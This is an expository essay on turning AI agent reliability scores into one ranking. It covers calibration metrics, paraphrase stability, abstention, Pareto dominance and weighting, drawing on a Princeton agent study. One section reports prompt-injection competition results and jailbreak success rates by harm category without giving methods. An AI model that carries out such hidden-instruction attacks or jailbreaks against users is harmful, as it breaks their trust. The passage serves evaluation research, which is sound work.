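# Collapsing Multidimensional AI Reliability Profiles into a Single Ranking

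## Reliability profiles and what a single ranking keeps of them

An AI system can be good at its task and still be hard to rely on. It may solve a problem in one run and fail the same problem in the next, or give a wrong answer with complete confidence. Evaluators therefore score several properties separately, and a system's scores together form its reliability profile. Buyers, regulators and people who run leaderboards often want something shorter, a single ranking that places every system above or below every other. To produce one, someone has to decide how far a strength in one property may offset a weakness in another. Reasonable people decide this differently, and their decisions can change the order.

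Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine a software team whose coding assistant attaches a confidence figure to every bug it reports. The team lets the assistant block a code change whenever that figure exceeds 85%. After a month, the team discovers that reports marked 90% are right only 55% of the time and that dozens of good code changes have been held up.

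Paraphrase stability is how well performance holds when a user rewords a request without changing its meaning. In another of the paper's scenarios, a traveller asks a booking assistant for a flight on "Friday morning" and gets it. A colleague asks for the same flight on "Friday AM", and the assistant searches the wrong date and books the wrong flight.

Adversarial robustness is how well a system's behaviour holds up against inputs designed to make it fail. Suppose an airline's service agent skips the identity check because a caller has volunteered a booking reference. This caller owns the booking, so no harm is done, but a fraudster who guesses a reference can skip the check in the same way.

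The last property, abstention, means declining to answer, ideally when the answer would probably be wrong. The standard example of failure is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. The customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages. The dispute would not have arisen if the chatbot had declined to answer and referred him to the staff.

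### Why people want one order

To pick a model to build on from fifteen candidates with twelve scores each, a developer has to turn 180 numbers into a single choice. A public buyer must also defend the choice to the losing bidders, which is easier with a rule that anyone can recompute. Rabanser and colleagues hope that reliability metrics will give regulators auditable criteria for whether an agent is ready for use, a question that calls for a pass mark more than a rank.

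Plotting reliability against release date also requires one number per model. The same study's main finding is a trend of this kind, that over 24 months of releases accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced plans for a "reliability index" that they hope will push companies to work on reliability. In the same post, they call for reliability profiles alongside accuracy figures. Some leaderboard operators also want both an index and a profile. Arena, a public site that compares models, ranks 69 of them for agent work by one index and shows separate ranks beside it for signals such as task completion and steerability.

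### The Princeton study

The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University is a good test case because it includes both the profile and the ranking. They define an agent as a language model plus the software that lets it browse the web, run code or change records in a database. They tested 15 agents, built on models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

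The agents were tested on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They answered 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. In the airline tasks from τ-bench, the agent handles customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds under the airline's rules. Other researchers had already found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group kept the remaining 26.

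Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They reworded the instructions, including by adding typos and abbreviations. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout. They also changed data formats and field names without changing the content. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

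The twelve metrics fall into four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money. Predictability covers whether the agent's confidence tracks its actual success. Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when faults occur or when formats or wording change. Safety is defined narrowly as how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because averaging can hide rare but severe failures.

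That score includes only two of the four properties listed earlier. Calibration counts through predictability. Paraphrase stability counts as "prompt robustness", one of three equal parts of robustness, and so makes up one ninth of the total. The study excludes adversarial attacks, so an agent could top this ranking and be easy to attack. The study also does not test abstention directly. The agent is asked about its confidence only after it has finished, so the answer does not show whether it would have declined the task. The closest measure is a score, described in the March 2026 version of Princeton's *Methodology*, for how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks worth keeping from the ones to set aside. The group computes that score but leaves it out of the overall figure.

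The table shows the first eight of the 15 rows in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public leaderboard, as of 25 November 2026. The letters follow the published order.

| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Accuracy | Safety | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .82 | .84 | .94 | .87 | 74.6% | .99 | .84 |
| B | .84 | .80 | .95 | .86 | 79.0% | .97 | .90 |
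| C | .77 | .81 | .97 | .85 | 80.0% | 1.00 | .90 |
| D | .78 | .80 | .94 | .84 | 79.1% | .98 | .85 |
| E | .77 | .79 | .95 | .84 | 66.5% | .98 | .87 |
| F | .72 | .82 | .96 | .84 | 71.1% | .98 | .95 |
| G | .70 | .71 | .99 | .80 | 50.3% | .95 | .96 |
| H | .73 | .74 | .92 | .80 | 62.2% | .96 | .80 |

C is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, D is Gemini 3.1 Pro and H is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of their rows averages the model's two benchmark results from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Row F is GPT-5.5, averaged the same way from its *Agent* page on Princeton's site. The other letters stand for four more of the study's models, and the argument doesn't depend on which ones they are.

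These figures are too coarse to settle which agent is best. D, E and F have the same overall score when rounded to two decimals. Half the weight of every figure comes from only 26 airline tasks, so changing one task from failure to success in all five runs raises an agent's accuracy on them by almost four points. The researchers also ran each benchmark with one piece of agent software and warn that another could produce different profiles. The figures can still show how a ranking rule behaves on real data.

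Reliability is worth ranking separately from accuracy because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. An owner can keep an agent away from a kind of task it always fails, but this doesn't work if the agent fails on different tasks in each run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent and could state full confidence without ever being wrong, but they say no current agent is near that point on realistic tasks. The best accuracy in the table is 80%. The reliability and accuracy rankings also differ there, with A first on overall reliability but fourth on accuracy, and D and E tied on reliability even though their accuracies are more than twelve points apart.

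### Dominance

Some systems can be compared without judging which property matters more. One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates E because it scores higher on consistency (.84 against .77) and predictability (.80 against .79) and the same on robustness (.95). B is therefore at least as good a choice however a buyer weights the three measures.

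B is more consistent and slightly more robust than A, but A is more predictable. Neither dominates the other, so the scores alone don't determine which should rank higher.

Comparing every pair this way leaves the undominated set, or Pareto set, which contains the systems that no other system dominates. Among the 15 agents, these are A, B, C, F and G. A and B both dominate D, and B and C both dominate E. All of the first five dominate H, and each of the seven agents lower on the tracker is dominated by at least one of the top three. F is undominated because only A has better predictability, and A is less robust. G is undominated because no other agent matches its robustness score of .99.

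The published order places D and E fourth and fifth, above F and G in sixth and seventh, even though other agents dominate D and E and none dominates F or G. The arithmetic is correct. The average never places an agent above one that dominates it, and D does rank below A and B, as E ranks below B and C. But neither D nor F dominates the other, so the average has to weigh F's lower consistency against its higher predictability and robustness, and D ranks narrowly higher.

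More precise scores could overturn some of the dominance verdicts. Each of the four verdicts against D and E involves a tie at two decimals. For example, A and D both score .94 on robustness, and if a third decimal put D ahead, A would no longer dominate it. B would still dominate D unless a third decimal also put D ahead on predictability, where the two are tied.

Being undominated is also weak evidence that an agent is good. G completes half of its tasks and has the lowest predictability of the eight, but it stays in the set because of one measure. The set tends to grow as evaluators add measures, since each new one gives another agent a chance to be best at something. Adding accuracy brings in D, because its 79.1% beats B's 79.0%. Adding prompt robustness as a separate measure also brings in the tenth-place agent, which has an accuracy of 27.6%. With enough measures, almost every agent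 is undominated, and the concept no longer helps distinguish between them.

A Pareto frontier is useful with two or three measures. The Princeton group's wider agent leaderboard already marks which models lie on the frontier of accuracy and cost. Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5* page shows that model on the frontier for one benchmark, with 77.78% accuracy at a cost of $87.16. No rival was both cheaper and more accurate, but readers still have to decide what a point of accuracy is worth.

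### What the order drops

One agent dominates the other in nine of the 28 pairs among the eight agents in the table. In the other 19, each agent is better on at least one dimension, but the ranking still places one above the other. So for about two thirds of the pairs, the order depends on the averaging rule as well as the scores, and a reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell which pairs these are. For example, E ranks below B because E is no better on any dimension, but F ranks below E because F is less consistent, even though it is more predictable and more robust.

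The ranking also omits the sizes of the gaps. D and F are two places apart but differ by less than 0.01 points, while F and G are adjacent and differ by 0.04. Someone who sees only the places will treat the gap between fifth and sixth like the gap between sixth and seventh, though a rerun could easily reverse the first pair.

The order also hides which measure produced a gap. A's lead over B comes entirely from predictability, since B is ahead on the other two measures. That matters to a buyer who does not plan to use the agent's confidence figures. F trails D by .06 on consistency and leads by .02 on each of the other two measures. The consistency gap matters most to an airline that must not grant a refund to one customer and refuse it to the next. For a brainstorming tool, the same gap may even count in F's favour, because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an assistant that produces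 the same ideas every time is poorly suited to that job. They invite users to reweight or drop measures to suit their use, but a published ranking applies one set of weights for all its readers.

Rules for combining scores differ in whether they allow such trades. Under a compensatory rule, strength on one measure can make up for weakness on another. The plain average works this way. G is .03 behind H on both consistency and predictability but .07 ahead on robustness, so its average is slightly higher. Under a non-compensatory rule, some weaknesses cannot be made up for. If a buyer requires a consistency of at least .75, that rules out F, G and H, however robust they are. The Princeton researchers use a compensatory rule for their overall score. For decisions, they recommend a non-compensatory rule, under which an agent must reach minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from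 a trial to real customers.

Even the profile in the table loses information, because each figure averages results from two quite different tasks. F is sixth overall but second of 15 on Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, with an overall score of .89 and a consistency of .84. On GAIA's open-ended questions, its consistency is .61. An airline choosing by overall rank would pass over one of the strongest candidates for its kind of work.

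The most practical loss is that the ranking hides a weakness in its top agent, A, which scores .84 on prompt robustness, tenth of the 15. A's overall robustness score of .94 barely shows this either, because it averages 1.00 under faults, .98 under changed formats and .84 under rewording. Most agents handle faults and format changes well, so those two scores bring nearly all agents' averages to a similar level and dilute the larger differences under rewording. Rewording has so little weight in the overall reliability score that raising A from .84 to G's .96 would add about .013.

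The effect is larger for a company whose customers phrase requests in their own words. A keeps roughly 84% of its accuracy when the wording changes, so it would complete about 63 tasks in 100 instead of about 75. The same rough calculation gives 72 for C, 71 for B, 68 for F and 67 for D, so A, the leader, would rank fifth of the eight on reworded requests.

Ranking by prompt robustness alone would not solve the problem, because the metric compares an agent only with itself. G has the best score but would complete only about 48 tasks in 100. An old, small model is the extreme case. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page records a perfect 1.00 for rewording, but the model completes only 20.5% of the tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose.

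## Putting calibration, paraphrase stability, adversarial robustness and abstention into numbers

Like the rewording score, other common reliability metrics can describe a single system fairly but mislead when someone compares two systems that differ in accuracy, in how often attackers tried to break them, or in how many questions they answered.

### Calibration

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It attaches a confidence of .9 to 60 of its answers and gets 45 of those right (75%). It attaches .6 to the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

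$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The gaps in the example are .15 and .05, so the ECE is .6 × .15 + .4 × .05 = .11. Perfect calibration gives 0. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 − ECE so that higher is better, and Princeton's *Methodology* uses ten bins of equal width.

An agent can have a low ECE without giving useful confidence figures. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two agents that review code. The first always states 70% confidence, while the second states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the first has an ECE of 0 and the second has an ECE of .125, but only the second agent's figures help a team decide which reviews to check.

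The constant agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The constant agent scores .5, the chance level, and the other agent scores 1. The system with 100 answers scores only .56, despite its fairly low ECE. Good discrimination is useful even with poor calibration, because a team can automate the most confident half of the decisions and send the rest to staff.

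The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where *c_i* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y_i* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The constant agent scores .21 and the other .03, so the Brier score puts them in the sensible order. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. Princeton's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score.

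### How accuracy distorts calibration scores

ECE and the Brier score both depend on how often a system is right. Suppose two systems attach a confidence of .95 to every answer. One is right 60% of the time, which gives it an ECE of .35 and a Brier score of .36. The other is right 80% of the time, which gives it an ECE of .15 and a Brier score of .18. The more accurate system looks far better calibrated, even though both express confidence in the same way.

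Agent C in the Princeton table may be a real case. An agent that always claimed complete certainty and was right 80% of the time would score .80 on calibration, .80 on predictability and .50 on discrimination. C's accuracy is 80.0%, and its scores on Princeton's tracker are .80, .81 and .54. Its discrimination ties for the lowest of the 15 agents, yet its predictability is third among the eight in the table. G separates its successes from its failures better (.64) but scores only .71 on predictability. An agent that always stated its true overall success rate would score .84 on predictability at C's accuracy and .75 at G's, so even honest agents get different scores if their accuracies differ.

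*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this effect for two models that are overconfident in every bin, with the same average confidence on right answers and the same average confidence on wrong answers. The more accurate model's ECE is lower by the difference in accuracy multiplied by (1 − confidence when right + confidence when wrong). If those averages are .9 and .8, a 20-point lead in accuracy lowers ECE by .18.

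They then compared eight pairs of models with public weights. Three pairs consisted of a small and a large model from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS). The other five consisted of the same model at two levels of reasoning (three sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-OSS). The models answered 5,339 questions, which included factual questions from FreshQA and TriviaQA, multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and reasoning problems from LiveBench. The researchers measured each model's confidence in three ways. They asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, recorded the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true, and sampled ten answers to find the share that matched the first.

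Across the 40 combinations of model pair and question set, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to its partner's. This alone doesn't prove that accuracy distorts the comparison, since stronger models might also be better judges of their own answers. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated it with three controls:

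- **Instance alignment** keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two have equal accuracy on what remains. It kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.
- **Distribution alignment** keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers to match the weaker model's accuracy. To bring a model from 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts as .75 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.
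- **Candidate alignment** has both models rate the same pool of answers, one from each model, so neither benefits from having written better answers.

The controls often changed which model looked better calibrated. The eight pairs, five question sets and three confidence methods make 120 cases, and applying three controls to both ECE and the Brier score gives 720 comparisons. The model that looked better calibrated changed in 265 of them, or 37%. When the researchers resampled the questions, 122 of those changes held up in at least 95% of the resamples. For ECE, at least one control changed which model scored better in 71.7% of the 120 cases, though each case had three chances to count, which raises the figure. It falls to 25.8% under a stricter test, which requires the original and adjusted gaps to be clearly different from zero and opposite in sign. Changes were much rarer when the two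 models' accuracies were within ten points of each other.

The ranking also depends on which control is used. On TriviaQA, the large Qwen2.5 model is right 72% of the time and the small one 41%. When the researchers asked for a number, the large model had the lower ECE (.206 against .328). Distribution alignment reverses the order (.400 against .328), instance alignment produces a near tie (.276 against .270), and candidate alignment leaves the large model well ahead (.186 against .284).

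Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default, but it can penalise a well-calibrated model. Suppose one model says 80% and is right 80% of the time, and another says 60% and is right 60% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the stronger model to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of .20, because the procedure counts more failures than the model made. A buyer whose questions resemble the test questions is better served by the raw ECE, which estimates the gap between confidence and accuracy in use. The adjusted figures suit someone who wants to know whether a model has become better at judging its own answers. They also matter in a ranking that already includes accuracy, where raw calibration would partly count accuracy twice.

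### Paraphrase stability

Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness as a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded tasks}}{\text{accuracy on original tasks}},\ 1\right)$$

GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. An agent that completes 80 of 100 original tasks and 72 of the reworded ones scores .90.

The tenth agent on Princeton's tracker scores .91, slightly more than B and C, although its accuracy is only 27.6%. The ratio is also less stable for weak agents. Losing one task lowers the score to .80 for an agent that normally solves five of the 26 airline tasks, but only to .95 for one that normally solves 20. The ceiling adds a small bias, because an agent that happens to do worse on the reworded tasks loses points, but one that happens to do better gains none.

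A more basic problem is that the ratio compares totals. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in their original wording and 60 after rewording, but it now fails 20 tasks it had solved and solves 20 it had failed. Its score is 1.00, although the outcome changed on 40 tasks. To measure stability, an evaluator could count the tasks whose outcome changes after rewording and compare that count with the number that change between repeated runs of the same wording.

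The measure also assumes that the rewordings keep the meaning, but the model that writes them can change it. In one of the study's examples, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which omits that the bags are checked. If an agent then failed to book checked luggage, the metric would count the failure as sensitivity to wording. The published scores used a different style of rewording from the one in this example, but any automatic paraphrase carries the same risk.

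### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under identical conditions. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, .36 if one run differs from the other four, and .04 if the runs split three to two.

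The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. The researchers wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy, but the score can surprise readers who take it as a mark of quality. The last agent on Princeton's tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores .80, the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, while F completes 71.1% and scores .71.

The preprint used a different formula, which still appears in the March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology*. It divided the sample variance of the outcomes by *p*(1 − *p*) and subtracted the result from 1. If four of five runs succeed, *p*(1 − *p*) is .16, but the sample variance is .20, because that estimator divides by one less than the number of runs. The ratio is 1.25 and the score is −.25, which the software raised to 0. Every task on which the runs disagreed scored 0 for the same reason, so the overall score,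 which was supposed to be smooth, was just the share of tasks with unanimous results.

Four readers reported the mistake independently. Princeton attributes it to the choice of variance estimator, but changing the estimator alone would not have fixed it. For pass/fail outcomes, the plain variance of the observed runs is *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio would have been 1 and the score still 0. The new formula also changes the divisor to .25, the largest variance possible for a pass/fail task, which gives a score of 1 − .16/.25 = .36.

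The correction can change how agents rank. Suppose one agent gets the same result in all five runs on 60 of 100 tasks and splits four to one on the rest, while another gets the same result in all five runs on 65 tasks and splits three to two on the rest. The old formula gives them .60 and .65, and the new one gives them .74 and .66. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are still not comparable. An agent whose results are coin tosses averages .20 over five runs and .10 over ten, because a short series often looks more regular than it is.

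### Adversarial robustness

The usual measure of adversarial robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. A lower rate is better. To interpret it, a reader has to know what counts as one attack, how many tries the attacker had and who judged the result.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to make agents misbehave by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as emails or web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is agent H in the Princeton table.

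An attacker can try repeatedly, so even a 0.5% success rate can make an eventual success likely. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − .995²⁰⁰, or 63%. At 8.5%, about 11 attempts give the same chance. Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, although real chances vary with the attacker's skill and the scenario. Test conditions also differed slightly, since most models ran with extended reasoning off, while three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran with it on.

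Many studies count a goal, such as obtaining a forbidden set of instructions, as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that more attempts can greatly raise the success rate. A goal with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. In a published comparison of two attack methods, one scored .89 with 392 responses per goal, while the other scored .31 with only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 unaltered prompts and got a success rate of .83. An earlier study had reported .31 for the same prompts with one response each.

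*The Great Pretender* (2026) varies how many repeated successes an attack needs before it counts. Raising the requirement from one to ten can sharply lower the attack's success rate on the same model, because prompts that worked once by luck no longer count.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which exactly half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, while the corresponding figures for the second system are 90% and 30%. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions with 19 models, the average success rate is 19.6% when a language model judges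 the attacks and 15.4% under a rule-based check.

An average over types of attack can conceal a severe weakness. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, tested 26 models and published rates by type of harmful request for some of them. Two of these models have almost the same average over four categories:

| Model | Economic crime | Violence | Copyright | Self-harm | Average | Worst |
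|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSK-Qwen-14B | 59.5% | 64.9% | 97.1% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 70.3% | 67.6% | 71.4% | 73.5% | 70.7% | 73.5% |

DPSK-Qwen-14B is slightly safer on average but much less safe when judged by its worst category, copyright violations, where an attacker would almost always succeed. Comparing worst cases makes sense when attackers can choose where to strike, but the worst case is also noisier than the average. Each percentage looks like a count out of about 35 prompts, and the maximum tends to pick out a category whose rate is high partly by chance.

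The AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI measures robustness by what an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. It was less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is agent D and ranks fourth in Princeton's reliability order, where attacks are not counted. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Because that figure is a lower bound, it can't be used to rank the two models against each other or be averaged as an exact value.

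Another option is to compare a system's behaviour under attack with its normal behaviour. The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a "Resilience Gap", which is the safety score in normal use minus the score under attack. All 39 models tested scored lower under attack. Like the ratio for rewording, the gap favours systems with low normal scores. A model that falls from 90 to 70 has a larger gap than one that falls from 50 to 45, but it is still safer under attack.

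### Abstention

Two numbers describe a system that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the questions it does answer, which for right-or-wrong questions is simply the error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) writes them as

$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{risk} = E[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g(x)=1]$$

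where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers question *x* and 0 if it abstains, *f*(*x*) is its answer, *y* is the right answer and *ℓ* is the loss. The idea is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking an error.

Neither coverage nor the error rate on answered questions is enough alone. Suppose one system answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 63 right, while another answers 95 and gets 80 right. Their error rates are 10% and 16%, so the first system looks better. But the second gives 17 more right answers, along with eight more wrong ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy on answered questions doesn't account for the coverage lost by abstaining.

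If a system gives a confidence for every answer, an evaluator can plot the whole trade-off between error rate and coverage. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 answers. Sorted by confidence, the top 50 answers contain two errors and the top 80 contain eight, so the error rate is 4% at half coverage, 10% at 80% coverage and 20% at full coverage. Joining such points gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it is better. Some models are trained to decide when to abstain, so they provide only one point on the graph. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares them with other systems at matched coverage, by adjusting the other system's threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

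How much a better confidence measure appears to help depends on which point of the risk-coverage curve is reported. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and compares confidence based on the average likelihood of the answer's words with confidence based on asking the model to verify its own answer. At 80% coverage, meaning the model answers 80% of the questions, self-verification lowers the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%, which looks like a moderate gain. For a user who accepts at most 10% errors, it raises coverage from 0.9%, which is too low to be useful, to 46.3%.

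Accuracy also complicates these figures. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, compares a model's error rate on a random half of the items with its rate on the half it is most confident about. Choosing the most confident half lowers the rate from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 46.4% to 33.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The reduction is larger for Llama in percentage points (13.2 against 9.2) but larger for Qwen as a share of its errors (about two thirds against less than a third). Even on its most confident half, Llama makes more errors than Qwen does on a random half. Princeton tries to remove the effect of accuracy from such comparisons with a score that compares the area under an agent's risk-coverage curve with the areas for perfect and random orderings of the same answers.

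The hallucination rate uses a different denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to language models and told them to answer only if they were confident. The rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{partly right} + \text{wrong} + \text{abstained}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%.

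Despite the gap between those rates, an answer from Haiku is about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 gives about 39 right answers and 49 wrong ones, because it answers 81% of the other 61 questions incorrectly. Haiku gives about 16 right answers and 22 wrong ones. Leaving aside partly right answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers are wrong and 58% of Haiku's. Haiku gives fewer wrong answers because it answers far fewer questions.

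The rate can also make a very accurate system look bad. A system that answers 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer, while a system that always abstains has a rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues therefore also publish an index that combines right and wrong answers, which requires deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong answer.

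### What arithmetic the numbers allow

Before combining these scores, an evaluator needs to know which differences and ratios are meaningful. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of measurement scales in 1946. On an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, only the order has meaning. One can take a median or count how often one system beats another, but an average depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the ranks. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so averages and differences are meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

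| Score | Scale | A sound statement | An unsound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in a ranking | Ordinal | A is above B | A leads B by as much as B leads C |
| Severity of a violation: low, medium, high | Ordinal | High is worse than medium | One high equals four lows |
| 1 − ECE, 1 − Brier | Interval | The gap between two agents is .08 | One agent is 9% better calibrated |
| ECE | Ratio | One agent's error is twice the other's | |
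| Coverage, error rate, attack success rate under fixed conditions | Ratio | One system fails half as often | |
| Cost of an attack | Ratio, where the cost is known | One model costs five times as much to break | Two models are equal because both exceed 14,000 dollars |

Subtracting calibration error from 1, so that higher is better, changes the ratio between two systems' scores but not the difference. A and B have calibration errors of .07 and .15, so B's error is more than twice A's. Their converted scores are .93 and .85, which are still .08 apart, but A now looks only about 9% better.

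In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues label safety violations as low, medium or high severity and weight them .25, .5 and 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks scores .99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. But the labels are ordinal, so they don't determine the right weights. If a high-severity violation were ten times as bad as a low one, the second agent would rank lower.

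It is harder to say what type of scale outcome consistency is on. It has a true zero and equal steps as a measure of variance. But if it is meant to measure how consistent an agent seems to a user, squaring 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, is one choice among many, and a different choice can change the order of the agents. Suppose one agent succeeds in four of five runs on every task. Another gets the same result in all five runs on 45 of 100 tasks and splits three to two on the rest. With the square, they average .36 and .47. With the plain distance |2*p* − 1|, which puts individual tasks in the same order, they average .60 and .56. An ordinal scale doesn't support averaging, and the impossibility theorems on combining rankings start from this kind of restriction.

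Prompt robustness has a true zero, but its unit differs from agent to agent. A gain of .06 means about four and a half more completed tasks in 100 for A, but fewer than two for the agent in tenth place. Converting the scores into completed tasks solves that problem. Calibration error can't be converted this way, so anyone who adds it to completed tasks has to decide how many tasks a given amount of calibration error is worth.

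## Averaging the scores: scales, weights and trade-offs

Averaging several scores sets how much a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. Whoever builds the average has to decide whether to rescale the scores, how much weight to give each measure, and which kind of mean to use. Statisticians have argued about these choices for decades in work on composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score for a country or an institution. The best known is probably the Human Development Index (HDI), in which the United Nations combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

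### Weights as exchange rates

Princeton's overall score is a weighted mean:

$$\text{score} = w_C \times \text{consistency} + w_P \times \text{predictability} + w_R \times \text{robustness}$$

The weights add up to 1, and Princeton sets each to one third. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) points out that the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one measure substitutes for the other. If consistency had twice the weight of robustness, an agent could gain .01 of consistency, lose .02 of robustness and keep the same score. With equal weights, a gain of .01 in one offsets a loss of .01 in the other.

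The order of D and F depends on this rate. D's .06 lead on consistency outweighs F's .02 leads on predictability and robustness whenever consistency has more than a quarter of the weight. When it has less, F ranks higher.

People tend to read a weight as how important a measure is, and the usual ways of choosing weights encourage this. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes several. In a budget allocation, experts divide a fixed number of points among the measures. In the analytic hierarchy process, they compare the measures two at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other. The handbook warns that once the resulting weights enter an average, they act as trade-offs between the measures, even if the experts meant them to express importance.

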